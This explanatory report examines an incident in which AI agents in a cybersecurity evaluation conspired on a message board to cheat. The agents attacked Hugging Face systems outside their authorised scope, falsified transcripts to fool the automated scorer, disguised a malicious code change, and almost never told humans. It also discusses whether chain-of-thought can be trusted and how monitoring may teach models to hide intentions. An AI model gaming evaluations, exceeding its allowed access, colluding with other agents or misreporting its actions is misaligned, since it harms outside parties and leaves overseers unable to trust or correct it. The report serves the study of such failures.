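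Other evidence supports the same conclusion without relying on these labels. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the message board concerned projects to deceive or tamper with the evaluation, and the attack grew out of that work. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test and sent others to look for a link. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This is some evidence about its motive, because an agent that mainly wanted solutions would have had less reason to stop looking. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may only have run out of time.

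Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. One that became an important coordinator hoped that old logs might contain something new, even if all the earlier attempts had failed. Others seem to have joined because everyone else was. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. Jervis's warning about overestimating an opponent's coordination applies here too, even though these agents did cooperate. Only a quarter of the 100 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason, and the agent that organised much of the earlier work sent only about a tenth of the assignments.

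Some agents took serious risks for the others, such as running experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. This is some evidence that they wanted to help, since an agent that cared only about its own score shouldn't do this. But several of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag too early, and one reasoned that it had almost nothing to lose. Another agent cancelled a risky experiment because it thought it was more likely to ruin its task than to learn anything useful.

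OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in certain settings, and the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions, which could also explain their helpfulness. An agent that had just read hundreds of messages about "the collective" might well repeat the phrase in its reasoning.

### Altered transcripts and unreliable readers

Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, in which an agent had falsified the record of what it did. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out more skilful falsifications that they had missed. As far as they could tell, the agents did this to deceive the automated scorer, not people. They found no sign that agents had manipulated their written reasoning for the same purpose.

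Missing transcripts could have been just as misleading. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that these contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. Such a search is also likely to miss agents that considered joining and decided against it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then took 100 random messages and traced 99 of them to an agent in the new collection. They concluded that the collection covered a little over 90 percent of activity on the board.

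That solved most of the problem of missing records but left far more text than three people could read, since many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. These readers made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One reader described how an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but did not make clear that this was malicious or deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

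The investigators worried that this bias had made the agents look more innocent, or better organised, than they were. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, though they had no specific evidence that it had. A reader can mislabel a motive without lying, by taking an agent's account at face value and passing on its excuses.

The terms of the investigation imposed some limits. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report and allowed only thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the removals didn't affect their important conclusions. They admit they made some decisions about the text partly because they want companies to invite outsiders again, but they stand by its substance. Their remit didn't include how the behaviour had arisen in training.

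The investigators' most important limit was that they couldn't question or rerun the main model. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use, even by its own researchers. The investigators could read what the copies had written but couldn't change the conditions and see how they behaved. An obvious experiment would be to give similar agents an isolated imitation of the test and tell half of them, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If the investigators are right, those agents should mostly stop trying to break in anywhere, because they could cheat without doing so. This test may still be possible with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result might not apply to the research model.

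### What OpenAI found in its training records

In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI said that the agents had tried to cheat by finding the solutions online, and described the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. OpenAI also reported that agents had tried to hide from the scorer how they had obtained the flag, but didn't present this as the main reason for the attack. The two accounts agree that the agents wanted to pass the test by cheating. They differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face, and the METR and Redwood investigators give more detailed evidence on that point.

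OpenAI could study how the behaviour had developed, which the outside investigators could not. It searched the reasoning from past training runs and found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the research model. In one case, an agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more common during one of the runs. Unauthorised communication between agents remained about as frequent overall, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

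These records make it likely that training had encouraged the habits behind the attack, but rewards may not have caused all of the rise in recorded cheating. A model that is getting more capable will find more opportunities to cheat, even if cheating earns it nothing. OpenAI also counted the cases by reading what the models wrote, so the count would rise if the models had become more open about cheating. A stronger test would repeat part of the training without rewarding cheating. Even then, the result would explain only why the model tends to look for shortcuts, not why a particular agent joined the attack on 11 July.

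Another finding depends less on what the agents wrote. Across many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Yet these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Compared with a task that some model had solved, an unsolved one was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there. This strongly suggests that agents turned to the board when they couldn't succeed in the intended way. OpenAI adds that agents with more time to reason were more likely to take part, which also fits, because an agent with an easy task would usually have finished before it found the board.

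OpenAI also changed the instructions. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the system prompt and surrounding software from its Codex product, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of the rate with the simpler prompts used for research models. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the setting, as did the cheating at chess and the resistance to shutdown.

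The original instructions already said that only the intended weakness would count, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they had merely misunderstood. The result is also preliminary, and OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so nobody can tell which mattered more. The test may have used a different model, since the main research model was no longer available to researchers. A model that behaves better under a stricter prompt may have understood what people want, or may have learned that this kind of prompt goes with closer supervision.

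The two reports seem to conflict about tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use different records from those transcripts, but neither report explains the difference. Until someone does, investigators of a similar incident should check what an agent did against a record that it couldn't have accessed.

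### How far to believe what a model writes

Experiments with hints show that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that affected its answer. As Summerfield and colleagues describe them, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question, for example by including an answer that a person had supposedly given. The models often switched to the suggested answer, but their reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 percent of these cases. (Elsewhere the same paper gives this as the share of cases in which the models failed to mention it, which doesn't fit the conclusion that their reasoning was unfaithful.)

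Some researchers suspect that a model that doesn't mention a hint in its written reasoning is hiding it. Summerfield and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often such omissions would happen by chance, and that researchers dispute whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning at all. A model may also leave out the hint because its training never required a complete account.

Whatever the reason, an admission and a silence don't have the same value as evidence. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model used a hint, that it mentions a hint in 25 percent of the cases where it uses one, and that it never mentions one otherwise. If it mentions the hint, it used it. If it doesn't, the probability that it used it is still

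(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43%.

The model's silence has barely changed the estimated probability that it used a hint. If the model admitted using hints 90 percent of the time, silence would lower that probability to 9 percent. An investigator therefore needs to know roughly how often the model admits using hints before treating silence as a sign that it didn't use one.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were often frank. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue, because its task was impossible and the other agents were doing it. Such remarks are hard to explain as attempts to look good. They also rule out, at least for those agents, the kind of confusion that Rajamanoharan and Nanda proposed to explain the results of the shutdown experiment. The agents' stated interest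 in the scorer is also credible because they spent days acting on it.

The agents' omissions are harder to interpret. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding from people. Because the agents wrote so openly about deceiving the scorer and getting past automated security checks, their silence about hiding from people is probably more informative than a model's silence about a hint. It doesn't show that they wanted people to know, though. A search of the whole collection found only three to six cases of an agent considering telling a human what was going on, and none of them did.

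The agents may also have been frank because of how OpenAI trained them. Summerfield and colleagues cite evidence that when developers monitor a model's reasoning during training to prevent cheating, the model can learn to leave its intentions out of that reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, and the investigators suggest that this may be why the agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read it. An agent that falsifies its actions but admits it in its reasoning is fairly easy to investigate. Future models may be less open, particularly if they learn from published reports that investigators read their reasoning.
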